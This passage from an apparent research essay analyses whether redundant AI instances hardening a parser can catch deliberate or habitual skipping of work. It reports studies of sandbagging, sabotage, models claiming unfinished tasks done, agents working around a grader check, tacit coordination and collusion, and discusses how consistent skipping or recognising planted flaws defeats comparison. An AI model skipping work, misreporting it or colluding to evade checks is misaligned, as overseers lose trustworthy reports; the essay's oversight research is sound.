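The third 2026 study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the union rule. It examined pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing on an input only if both programs failed. The AI programs came from 14 models in four languages, and the human ones came from a contest site's archive that predates AI coding tools. Each was written to solve one of three small mathematical problems.

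The measure is an improvement ratio:

R = average failure probability of one program / average failure probability of a pair

If failures are independent and a program fails with probability p, a pair fails with probability p², so R = p / p² = 1/p. Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs step by step, which shows how R changes as the remaining programs get better. These are some of their results:

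| Problem and average failure probability | R if independent | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest number sequence, 0.0001 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 0.00001 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Pairs of AI-written programs improved reliability a great deal, but on all three problems the improvement was smaller than if the programs had failed independently. They beat pairs of human-written programs on the first problem but not always on the other two.

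Pairing a human program with an AI program usually worked best, and in some cases the two failed together less often than independent programs would. The first problem shows why. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. The two groups tended to fail on different inputs, as Littlewood and Miller's formula requires.

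Pairs in different programming languages also did well. At an average failure probability of 0.00005, pairing AI programs in C++ and Java gave a ratio of 44,378 on the first problem, more than twice the 20,000 that independence predicts. This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. Ron and colleagues found that 81 of 146 cross-language pairs of failing programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit from mixing languages. The result from 224 problems is probably the better guide. Hardening work often requires a particular language anyway, since a project that needs its parser in Rust has little use for a Java version.

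Almeida and colleagues warn against taking the most extreme ratios literally. After they removed the weaker programs, nearly all of those left were perfect, so a single remaining type of fault could dominate the result. A high ratio can also come from pairing a good program with a poor one. In one case, pairing human-written programs with programs from small, freely downloadable models gave a ratio of 2.9 million, but almost all of that improvement came from the human-written program.

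They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On two of the three problems, a higher temperature made pairs of AI programs more diverse. But on the factorial problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

### The case for redundancy

Compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, seem to be a clear exception to this pattern. According to Regehr's blog, his group spent almost three years feeding random C programs to many compilers and comparing the results. The group reported about 300 bugs and never saw two independently written compilers produce the same wrong result.

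Regehr's explanation is that these bugs are deep inside the compilers, in the parts that make code faster. Each compiler represents programs differently there, so the developers of different compilers face different problems. He suspects that more of the difficulty in the launch program was in the specification itself, where everyone faces the same problem.

The group did not test some rarely used features of C, where Regehr thinks shared errors are quite possible. One of his readers also noted that this method can't detect a mistake that all the compilers share, but that doesn't explain why no two compilers ever agreed on a wrong answer while a third gave the right one.

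In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued more generally that several versions, even if they don't fail independently, may still be more reliable than the single good version a developer could realistically produce. The seventeenfold improvement in Knight and Leveson's data supports his argument, and Ron and colleagues see their own results as confirming it.

This argument assumes that the improvement persists as the individual versions get better, but it may not. In the example with 100 items, one instance misses 14% of the items and two together miss 9.25%, a ratio of about 1.5. Suppose a better model no longer misses any of the 90 easy items but still misses each of the 10 hard ones with probability 0.95. One instance then misses 9.5% of the items and two together miss 9.0%, so the second instance is hardly worth running. If the better model improves on the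 hard items instead, the second instance becomes more valuable.

Bishop adds a useful calculation about voting. Let p now be the probability that a version has no faults, and assume the worst, that all faulty versions fail in the same way. A vote among three is safe only if at least two are free of faults, which has probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If three versions are each correct with probability p and fail independently, a majority vote at p = 0.5 is also correct with probability 0.5, so the two extra versions add nothing. At p = 0.9, the vote is correct with probability 0.97. Below p = 0.5, voting is worse than using one version. If it is enough to stop when two versions disagree, which is another form of the disagreement flag, the pair is unsafe only if both are faulty. This has probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the pair is safe with probability 0.75, so two versions with a flag are safer than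 three with a vote.

### Separate groups reporting the same flaws

Maintainers of open-source software are now seeing uncoordinated AI-assisted searches find the same flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Lang (2026) writes that Red Hat receives reports of the same flaw from separate groups using AI. The duplicates arrive during the embargo, when the flaw is kept secret so that developers can fix it.

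In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. He says the invalid reports have so far each been invalid in a different way.

These are two maintainers' impressions, not measurements. Nobody knows how many groups were searching or which models they used, and with enough groups, some duplicates would turn up even if every search were independent. The impressions are also not direct evidence about the flaws that every group missed. But they fit the Eckhardt and Lee model, in which separate searches keep finding the easy flaws and missing the hard ones.

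All 25 runs in the Snyk study reported the same false SQL injection, so an organiser should not rely on agreement between searches to show that a report is valid. Agreement would still be a sign of validity if Bagnall's impression is right in general.

### What carries over to hardening

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies directly, because x can be an access in a parser just as well as an input to a program. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's data on a real codebase, the two runs of GLM-5.3 missed 138 and 150 of the 265 known flaws. If those misses had been independent, both runs would have missed about 265 × (138/265) × (150/265) = 78 of the same flaws, but they both missed 105. The true overlap is probably larger, since the 265 don't include flaws that no model found.

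The size of the effect in the code studies carries over less well to hardening. Contest problems are small, and Nogueira and colleagues chose ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for their models. Most of those models are small or well behind the best current ones. Nogueira and colleagues argue that such problems are a best case for independence, because real software is more ambiguous and has more complicated dependencies. That is plausible, but hardening also has some advantages. An instance can compile its code, run the project's tests and try again, while the models in the study had to write a complete solution without such feedback. Many migration items are also routine, which leaves fewer hard parts where instances might fail together.

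Regehr's distinction suggests that the instances will share more omissions than newly introduced errors. All four read the same C code, so a length that is hard to trace in the original is hard for all of them. But if A restructures the parser around one shared read function and D keeps 30 separate reads, they have different opportunities to make mistakes in the new code. Comparing versions should therefore expose bugs that a rewrite added more reliably than old flaws that it left in place. This advantage is smaller if the instances share a porting guide.

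Mistakes in the specification are especially dangerous because tests often fail to remove them. Bishop describes an early experiment on reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing. A proof checker doesn't catch such mistakes either.

When the organiser compares whole programs, error masking can make unrelated bugs look like one shared bug. If a parser first rejects any file with a wrong checksum, most random test files never reach the faulty code in any version. Unrelated bugs in A and B then show up only on the few files that get through. Checking each access separately, as in the coverage table, avoids this problem.

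An organiser can't establish from the hardening work itself that the instances fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Hardening has the same problem on a smaller scale. If four instances were independent, they would all miss the same access only about once in a dozen parsers, and the organiser wouldn't know about it without an answer key.

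## Whether deliberate skipping by one model family goes unseen

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why honest instances miss the same hard items. Deliberate skipping could overlap even more, because copies of one model might all leave out the same items for the same reason. This objection to redundant assignment has four steps:

1. Copies of one model share its dispositions, including any disposition to skip work.
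2. The disposition leads every copy to skip the same items.
3. Comparing the copies reveals only the differences between them.
4. The comparison therefore reveals none of the skipping.

As the Gradient Institute warns in *Scaling Sameness*, a failure that several AI agents share can look exactly like genuine agreement.

### Whether copies skip the same items

Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they share any habit that comes from training. Separate runs do repeat each other's mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course asked OpenAI models each multiple-choice question 50 times, using their own prompts. On 28% of the hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, meaning that at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right.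 On average, only two or three participants tried each question, so this is a weaker condition than it sounds. The study measured errors rather than skipped work, but it suggests that rewording the prompt often doesn't change what a model gets wrong.

Whether copies skip the same items depends on what triggers the skipping. A model might follow a rule about a class of items, such as leaving unprotected any access whose length comes from a subtraction. Copies following that rule would all skip the same accesses, because they read the same code. In October 2026, Finke and colleagues described test models that report easy vulnerabilities but withhold hard ones.

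If a model instead skipped items at random, comparison would work well. The copies would skip different items, and the union rule would recover most of them.

The skipping might also depend on context. Suppose a model skips certain items only when its prompt suggests that nobody will check the work, and half of all prompts do. If the four copies get the same prompt, they all skip those items in half of the assignments and never differ. If each copy gets a separately written prompt, all four skip the items in only one assignment in 16, and in 14 of 16 some copies skip them while others don't.

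This is a reason to vary what the copies see, even when they are runs of one model. The specification has to stay the same, but the organiser can change the wording around it and the order of the files. Such changes can matter a lot. When Ding reordered the four possible answers, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer in every order for only 56% of 48 questions. But varied prompts also make honest copies differ more, which gives the reviewer more to look at.

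Comparison does reveal only differences, but an organiser has other ways to find omissions. The organiser can use a list of items made in advance to spot one that every copy skipped, and mutation testing can expose a weak specification even if every copy wrote the same one. The objection therefore applies mainly to the parser's 15 unlisted accesses.

### How consistent the skipping has to be

Call the items that a rule tells the model to skip the targeted items. Let s be the probability that one copy skips a targeted item, and suppose that, given the rule, the copies do so independently. Then

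P(all k copies skip the item) = s^k

This is the same formula as for honest misses, but s may be close to 1. The copies disagree about an item unless they all skip it or all handle it, so for n targeted items

P(at least one disagreement) = 1 − (s^k + (1 − s)^k)^n

For four copies and 20 targeted items, this gives:

| s | All four skip a given item | At least one disagreement | Average number of disagreements |
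|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 99.98% | 6.9 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 98% | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The conclusion that comparison reveals nothing holds only if s is 1. Copies that skip 19 out of 20 targeted items are very consistent, yet four of them will almost certainly disagree somewhere. As s rises further, the chance of a disagreement drops quickly, and raising it again takes many more copies. For a 95% chance of at least one disagreement, the organiser would need 15 copies at s = 0.99 and 150 at s = 0.999.

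Nobody knows what s would be for a model that skipped deliberately. Honest omissions can be extremely consistent, like the request forgery flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 missed in every run of the Snyk study. A deliberate rule might be less consistent if it requires judgement, since a rule like skipping whatever looks hard to check has borderline cases. Suppose the copies always skip 15 of the 20 items but skip each of the other five only 80% of the time. The average is still 0.95, and the chance of at least one disagreement is 99%. But all the disagreements are about the five borderline items, so they don't directly reveal that the other 15 were skipped.

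Noticing a disagreement also fixes few of the skipped items. At s = 0.95, the union rule recovers about 3.7 of the 20. To find the rest, a reviewer has to infer what the skipped items have in common from three or four examples.

### How honest variation hides the disagreements

Honest runs differ so much that a few extra disagreements may not stand out. Suppose a module has 200 items. Four copies of a model skip each of 20 targeted items with probability 0.95 and honestly miss each of the other 180 with probability 0.2. If all of this happens independently, the average numbers are:

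| Copies that leave the item open | Other items | Targeted items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 16.3 |

The copies disagree about 106 ordinary items and about four targeted ones. A reviewer who takes the 110 disagreements in random order will probably spend most of the time on honest misses. Starting with the items that only one copy handled is much better, because there are about eight of these and more than three are targeted.

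Real modules can also contain accesses so difficult that an honest copy misses them, say, 95% of the time. These produce the same pattern as accesses skipped deliberately, so the table cannot distinguish the two. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is measured against a capability that may be unknown. As with clustered gaps, the organiser can test the capability by giving a fresh copy only the access in question to fix.

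### Whether deployed models skip work unprompted

Finke and colleagues trained their test models to withhold vulnerabilities, so their results show that selective skipping is possible but don't show that any model in normal use does it. They describe naturally occurring cases as limited.

The most direct test for deliberate underperformance found none. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated research tasks inside an AI company, where the models could choose to do the work badly. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused tasks openly, for example when the research would reduce a model's autonomy.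 Open refusal is a much smaller problem for an organiser than hidden skipping, because the organiser can give the item to another instance.

This result is reassuring about those four models, but they all date from 2025 and the tasks were AI research, not hardening. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident of getting away with it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

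There is more evidence of unplanned skipping. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes long experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with vague specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It typically skipped harder parts whose completion a program could not easily check. Opus 4.6 did the same, but less. When the user asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model usually said at once that it hadn't.

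The post's author does not think this is intentional sabotage and suspects that training rewarded the models for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious. The account is one person's experience, mostly with unusually difficult tasks, and the author expected the problem to shrink a lot within a year. It still matters for redundant assignment, because copies that habitually skip items that are hard to do and hard to check would probably leave many of the same accesses open, even without intending to hide anything.

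Some of this skipping depended on the order of the work. Opus 4.5 tended to declare a task finished shortly before its context was full. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token context, tended to do so after perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. If all the copies go through the files in the same order, they will all neglect the last ones. If each copy started at a different file, they would neglect different files, and the union rule could then fill many of the gaps.

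Asking each instance whether it did everything is also worthwhile, since it takes very little effort. If an instance admits to skipping items, the organiser can reassign them, but a denial is poor evidence that the instance did all the work, as the auditing games showed.

### What a second model family adds

Suppose A's model always skips the 20 targeted items. Running more copies of it will not recover any of them. An instance of another model that lacks the rule but misses half of these items by mistake will recover ten. A second instance of that model will recover five more if its misses are independent. The organiser will then see a disagreement on each of the 15 recovered items, even though A's model is consistent.

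How much of this benefit is real depends on how different the two families are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, where every answer is either right or one of several wrong options. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

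| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, a shared developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by more than five. Changing developers therefore does not guarantee very different errors, particularly if the organiser always picks the best model from each.

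Ding found something similar in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them, when chance would produce between four and five matches. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about the same. Chance could explain the smaller excess for Claude Opus 4.7. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, although some answers in the answer key may be wrong.

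These measures do not transfer directly to omissions. Kim and colleagues ask whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. There is only one way to leave an access open, so two models that both miss it always make the same error, even if they rarely both miss one. An organiser therefore needs to know how often both models miss the same access.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared mistake often won the vote. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

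That last figure supports the union rule less strongly than it appears to, because each question had only four options. If 15 models had all guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75^15 = 98.7% of the questions. The 15 models did know a lot of law, but with so many of them, one could also be right by luck, and the organiser of a law test could not pick out the right answer without already knowing it. In hardening, an instance is very unlikely to produce a file that crashes the parser by luck, and anyone can check whether the file works. The union rule is therefore more useful for vulnerabilities than for legal questions, as long as at least one model finds the flaw.

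The models in that study also grouped by ability more than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. An organiser who wants variety might benefit from including a somewhat weaker model that does poorly on different items, even if it finds fewer flaws in total.

### Choosing models that fail differently

It would help to know which models fail differently before starting the hardening work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They had no records of how the 38 models were made, so they used the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts to infer how different those processes were.

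Their method relies on file compression, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together saves a lot of space. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x and y joined together. The distance between them is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

If x compresses to 1,000 bytes, y to 1,200, and the two together to 1,900, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000) / 1,200 = 0.75. If y were an exact copy of x, the joined text would compress to little more than x alone, and the distance would be close to 0.

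Tieman and Markou then scrambled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the new distances could predict. The remainder reflects the order of the text, not just which characters each model uses. This correction is essential because without it, models that were further apart had slightly more correlated failures, not fewer.

With the correction, greater distance went with less correlated failure on all ten benchmarks tested. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.216, after allowing for how capable the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning. The measure of correlated failure was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant. Similarity in meaning did not predict correlated failure on its own, which was about the same for pairs with very similar and less similar answers.

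An organiser could run such a test cheaply on candidate models. But a correlation of −0.216 explains only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, so the test would be a rough guide at best. Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models answering questions. They did not test whether combining distant models gives better results, or study code or agents that can run tools.

### Shared errors and shared motives

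None of this shows that two families would deliberately skip the same items. Models can give the same wrong answer because they learned the same misconception, because one wrong option looks attractive, or because the question is flawed. The legal questions that all 15 models got wrong include one about a document the models did not receive and another that is ambiguous. A model that deliberately skips an item, by contrast, is able to do it. The similarity of two families' errors may therefore not indicate whether they share a disposition to skip work.

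To measure shared skipping, a researcher would first have to list the items that each of two models leaves open in a large assignment but reliably fixes when given them one at a time. The overlap between these lists would be better evidence of shared skipping than the overlap between the models' errors. It still wouldn't prove that the skipping was deliberate, since both models might struggle with large assignments.

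Model families could come to share a disposition through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If the first model's work consistently omits a certain kind of fix, the second may learn to omit it too. The same could happen if two developers bought the same training examples or both collected AI-written code from the internet. Developers might also reward similar behaviour independently. If several train on tasks where a grader rarely notices missing work, their models could all learn to leave out the parts that are hard to check.

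The developer's name is an imperfect guide to a model's family. One of the 15 models in the Colombian study came from Nvidia and another from Meta, but the Nvidia model is built on Meta's Llama 3.3. Other links may not be public. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The agreement doesn't show what the connection was, but an organiser shouldn't count the pair as two families.

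### When the judge resembles the model it judges

A second family finds things that A's model left out, but somebody still has to decide which findings are real. If another AI model does this, its similarity to the models it judges matters. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also studied this bias towards similar models and found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike.

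Suppose C reports that an access in the parser is dangerous, while A and B consider it safe. If the judge is a run of A's model, it may well side with A and B because it misreads the code in the same way. It may also share any disposition the model has to skip such accesses. The organiser should therefore not let A's model decide whether A's gaps matter. It would be better to use a model from a third family, and better still to run the file that C says crashes the parser.

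An instance's own account can also mislead the judge. According to Redwood Research, AI reviewers gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work when the user told them not to trust existing descriptions. But write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Reviewers were also less critical when the agent that did the work had written their instructions. So the organiser should write those instructions, name the kinds of omission to look for, and give the judge the code and logs before any instance's summary.

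### Planted items

All these comparisons need at least one instance to behave differently from the others. The organiser can instead plant a known flaw in the code beforehand and check whether each instance finds it. This works even if every instance misses the flaw, because the organiser already knows it is there.

The difficulty is that the organiser doesn't know which class of item a model might skip, and spreading the planted items thinly makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose there are ten classes, with two planted items in each, and an honest instance misses each planted item with probability 0.2. It misses both items in a given class with probability 0.04. The probability that this happens in at least one of the ten classes is

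1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 = 0.34

One honest instance in three would therefore seem to have a blind spot. With five planted flaws per class, an honest instance would miss all five in some class only 0.3% of the time, while a model that skips each flaw in one class with probability 0.99 would miss all five in that class 95% of the time. But this requires planting 50 flaws. And because an honest instance's misses cluster, even five misses in one class would not prove that the instance held back.

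Planted items must also resemble real ones. Suppose a model skips every real item in a class but recognises 90% of the planted ones and fixes those. It would miss only 10% of the planted items, so it would look better than an honest instance that misses 20%. The organiser would trust the model most in the class where it skips every real item.

Souly and colleagues tested how well models recognise artificial situations. They built a simulated coding environment, ran ordinary tasks in it, and asked models to tell a record of the simulation from a record of real use. The best model was right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But all the models they tested this way still picked out the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a separate reasoning step and 17.1% with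 one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

Flaws planted in a real hardening assignment have an advantage over those scenarios because the code, the tools and most of the work are genuine, so only the flaw can give the test away. A crude overflow in otherwise careful code would be easy to recognise, and so would a comment style found nowhere else in the project. Reintroducing one of the project's old bugs is more realistic, but a model may remember a public bug and its fix from training. A bug that the developers found privately, or a new one that a project programmer writes to match the surrounding code, might be safer. The organiser should record every planted flaw and check that all of them are gone before anyone uses the finished parser.

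## Coordination between instances

Suppose all four instances leave the same ten accesses in the parser open, but a fresh instance fixes each of them easily when it gets them one at a time. The four could probably have done the work. The coverage table still doesn't show why they all left out the same part, because three different causes produce the same table:

| Cause | What it requires of the instances | What isolation can do |
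|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | The same habit in every instance. None of them has to know that the others exist | Nothing |
| Tacit coordination | A belief that others are doing the same work, a reason to match them, and a choice obvious enough for all of them to make | It can't prevent this, but the organiser can withhold information and vary what looks obvious |
| Communication | A way to pass messages and a tendency to use it | It can prevent this for as long as it holds |

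Adding a second model family helps if the skipping comes from a disposition that only one family has. It helps less if the instances are communicating, since an instance can send a message to a different model as well as to a copy of itself.

### Matching an obvious choice

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without talking. If two people win a prize only when both name the same side of a coin, they usually succeed by choosing heads. Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out and each person expects the other to notice them.

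Two instances trying to skip the same work without communicating would face a similar problem. If each picked five of the parser's 50 accesses at random to skip, the chance of both picking the same five would be 1 in 2,118,760. They would match if both skipped the last five in the file, or the five that look hardest to check.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well models do this. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as to name a city or a colour. One version of the task asked only for a valid answer. Another promised a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, and a third promised a reward for giving a different one. The agreement rate is the probability that two separate answers are the same. If a model names one city 70% of the time and another city 30% of the time, two runs agree with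 probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The average rates were:

| Pair | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two runs of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The first column measures the shared disposition, and the rise from the first column to the second measures tacit coordination. Most of the agreement between copies would have occurred without any reward. The reward raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. Mixing models therefore lowers agreement without a reward, but it did not make the models respond less to a reason to match.

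Some of the coordination came from models changing their answers. Asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 only 5.8% of the time, but they chose it 78.8% of the time when matching was rewarded. The effect varied a lot by model. Instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 61% of the time with no reason to match, 85% when matching was rewarded, and 12% when differing was rewarded. Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92% or 93% throughout, so its agreement came entirely from its default tendencies.

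Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models had a smaller advantage over people. Their main test used multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham and pooled the answers of several models. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on what is familiar in a culture. Models from the same family matched each other better. Asking for more reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B often ended its longer explanations by choosing whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

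Shuffling the files for each instance removes cues that depend on file order. Cues such as difficulty are harder to remove, because the hardest function in a parser is still the hardest when the files are shuffled.

An informal test, *Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models*, suggests that copies can also make their invented explanations more consistent when a prompt asks them to. In all these experiments, however, the prompt gave the copies the goal of matching each other. An instance doing hardening work would have to work out for itself that other instances exist and that leaving out the same things they do is useful.

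An organiser could adapt Ballestero and colleagues' design to distinguish the causes. The organiser would give every pair of instances the same assignment, but tell only some pairs that several instances are doing the same work and that someone will compare the results. All instances would run at different times on separate machines, so they could not communicate. If uninformed pairs share 40% of their gaps and informed pairs share 60%, the extra overlap may be tacit coordination. But the announcement could also make instances work harder and miss fewer easy items, so that more of their remaining gaps are hard items, which honest instances tend to miss together.

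The organiser could also read the instances' reasoning, where it is available. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models often wrote openly about which answer would stand out. If an instance wrote about which accesses the others were likely to skip, that would be much better evidence of coordination than overlap in the table.

Hiding from an instance that the others are copies of it may not help much. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced either an identical copy or another person, the models' reasoning changed but their average results hardly did. It would make more sense not to tell the instances that their results will be compared.

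### When skipping together pays as well as working

Even instances that can coordinate need some reason to do so. Suppose a developer gives A and B ten points each unless the comparison reveals that one of them skipped work, in which case that instance gets nothing. Suppose also that doing the full work costs an instance two points, perhaps through a penalty for using many tokens, and that A and B would skip the same items. In each cell, A's points come first:

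| | B works | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 8, 8 | 8, 0 |
| A skips | 0, 8 | 10, 10 |

If both instances skip the work, the comparison finds no difference and both get the full ten points. They would also get ten points each if both did the work, so skipping is better for them only because they lose something by working.

Both working and both skipping are Nash equilibria, meaning neither instance can gain by changing its choice alone. A gets eight points for working, whatever B does. For skipping, A gets ten if B also skips and nothing if B works. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which one choice is safe and the other earns more points only if both players make it.

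Let q be the probability that B skips. Skipping gives A 10q points on average and working gives it eight, so A does better on average by skipping only if q is above 0.8. With four instances, all three of the others have to skip. If each skips independently with probability q, q³ must be above 0.8, so q must be above about 0.93. Copies of one model don't decide independently, however, and an instance that tends to skip has good reason to expect the same of its copies.

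Dilip Mookherjee showed in 1984 that this problem can arise when an employer pays workers by comparing their results. The scheme may have one equilibrium in which everyone works and another in which everyone shirks, and the workers may all prefer the second.

One remedy is a bonus, b, for finding what the other instance left out. An instance that works while the other skips then gets 8 + b. If b exceeds two, the payoff lost by working, this is more than the ten it would get by skipping too, so joint skipping is no longer an equilibrium. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each instance does better by working whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both skipped.

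Jean Tirole's 1986 theory of collusion applies when one instance reviews another. In his model, a firm relies on a supervisor to report on a worker, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to keep quiet. To prevent this, the firm has to make an honest report worth more to the supervisor than the bribe. Laffont and Martimort (1997) studied colluders who don't know each other's private information, such as their costs. Each may misstate their own information to get a better deal, which makes it harder to reach an agreement. This is probably less of a problem for copies of one model, which can predict each other from their own reasoning.

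The bonus could fail between copies for a similar reason. If A and B always make the same choice, they never reach an outcome where only one of them works, so neither earns the bonus. Each gets eight points if both work and ten if both skip.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies behave like this. They gave 13 models single-round games with no communication and told each model only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and a score of 1 matched the best joint result. In the stag hunt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma it scored between 0.47 and 0.60, although a purely self-interested player would betray the other and score 0. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of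 game. A bonus that would keep unrelated instances working might therefore be only partly effective between copies.

The ability seems weaker in larger groups. In games with four to six players split into two teams, most models did worse than the equilibrium once each player had three choices. But only small, freely downloadable models played these games, because running the two leading models would have cost too much. Four copies of a leading model might do better.

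In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the experiment closest to hardening, two agents each check a Python function for bugs, exchange short messages, and accept or reject each other's work. They then learn whether they got a reward and write private notes that they keep for the next round. For each of three models from different families, the researchers selected 15 pairs that began to collude within ten rounds, so the number doesn't show how common collusion is. The agents had messages, repeated rounds, memory and a reward, all of which an organiser can withhold.

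### Whether the theory applies to trained models

Like relative evaluation, the payoff table applies most directly when a developer uses the comparisons in training. Suppose a developer scores each attempt against the average of the others. If every attempt skips the same item, they all get the same score, and training doesn't discourage skipping it. If one attempt handles the item and the grader notices, that attempt scores above average, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A grader that rewards unique valid findings therefore works like the bonus, as long as some attempts differ.

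After training, the theory matters only if the model acts as though someone were scoring it against the others. Models sometimes act on a scoring rule that nobody is using. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that already had an answer that would have earned full marks, but spent days trying to get around a check on how they got it. They believed the grader would make this check, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it.

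An instance with the same kind of belief about a comparison might behave as the payoff table predicts, even if the organiser never rewards or punishes anyone. But it might equally expect an answer key or a planted flaw, and then skipping together would no longer look safe. Occasional planted flaws are useful because they make skipping together risky.

### Drexler's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can use several AI systems safely without trusting any of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes having some systems suggest answers while others compete to find faults in them. A single honest critic could then expose a deception. He lists conditions that make collusion harder, and redundant assignment meets only some of them:

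| Condition that hinders collusion | Four instances hardening the parser |
|---|---|
| Many systems | Only four |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Yes, for skipping an item, if the organiser uses the union rule or the disagreement flag |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | A and B are copies. C and D come from another family, but all four have the same task |
| Limited communication | Depends on the isolation |
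| Single decisions that the others can't observe | Yes, if each instance works once and never sees the results |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Partly, since an instance may guess that others are doing the same work |

Drexler argues that these conditions are practical and often useful anyway. For example, developers already want varied systems because varied answers and critics improve quality. An organiser could add opposed objectives by having a fifth instance search the finished parsers for omissions and crediting it for each valid one it finds.

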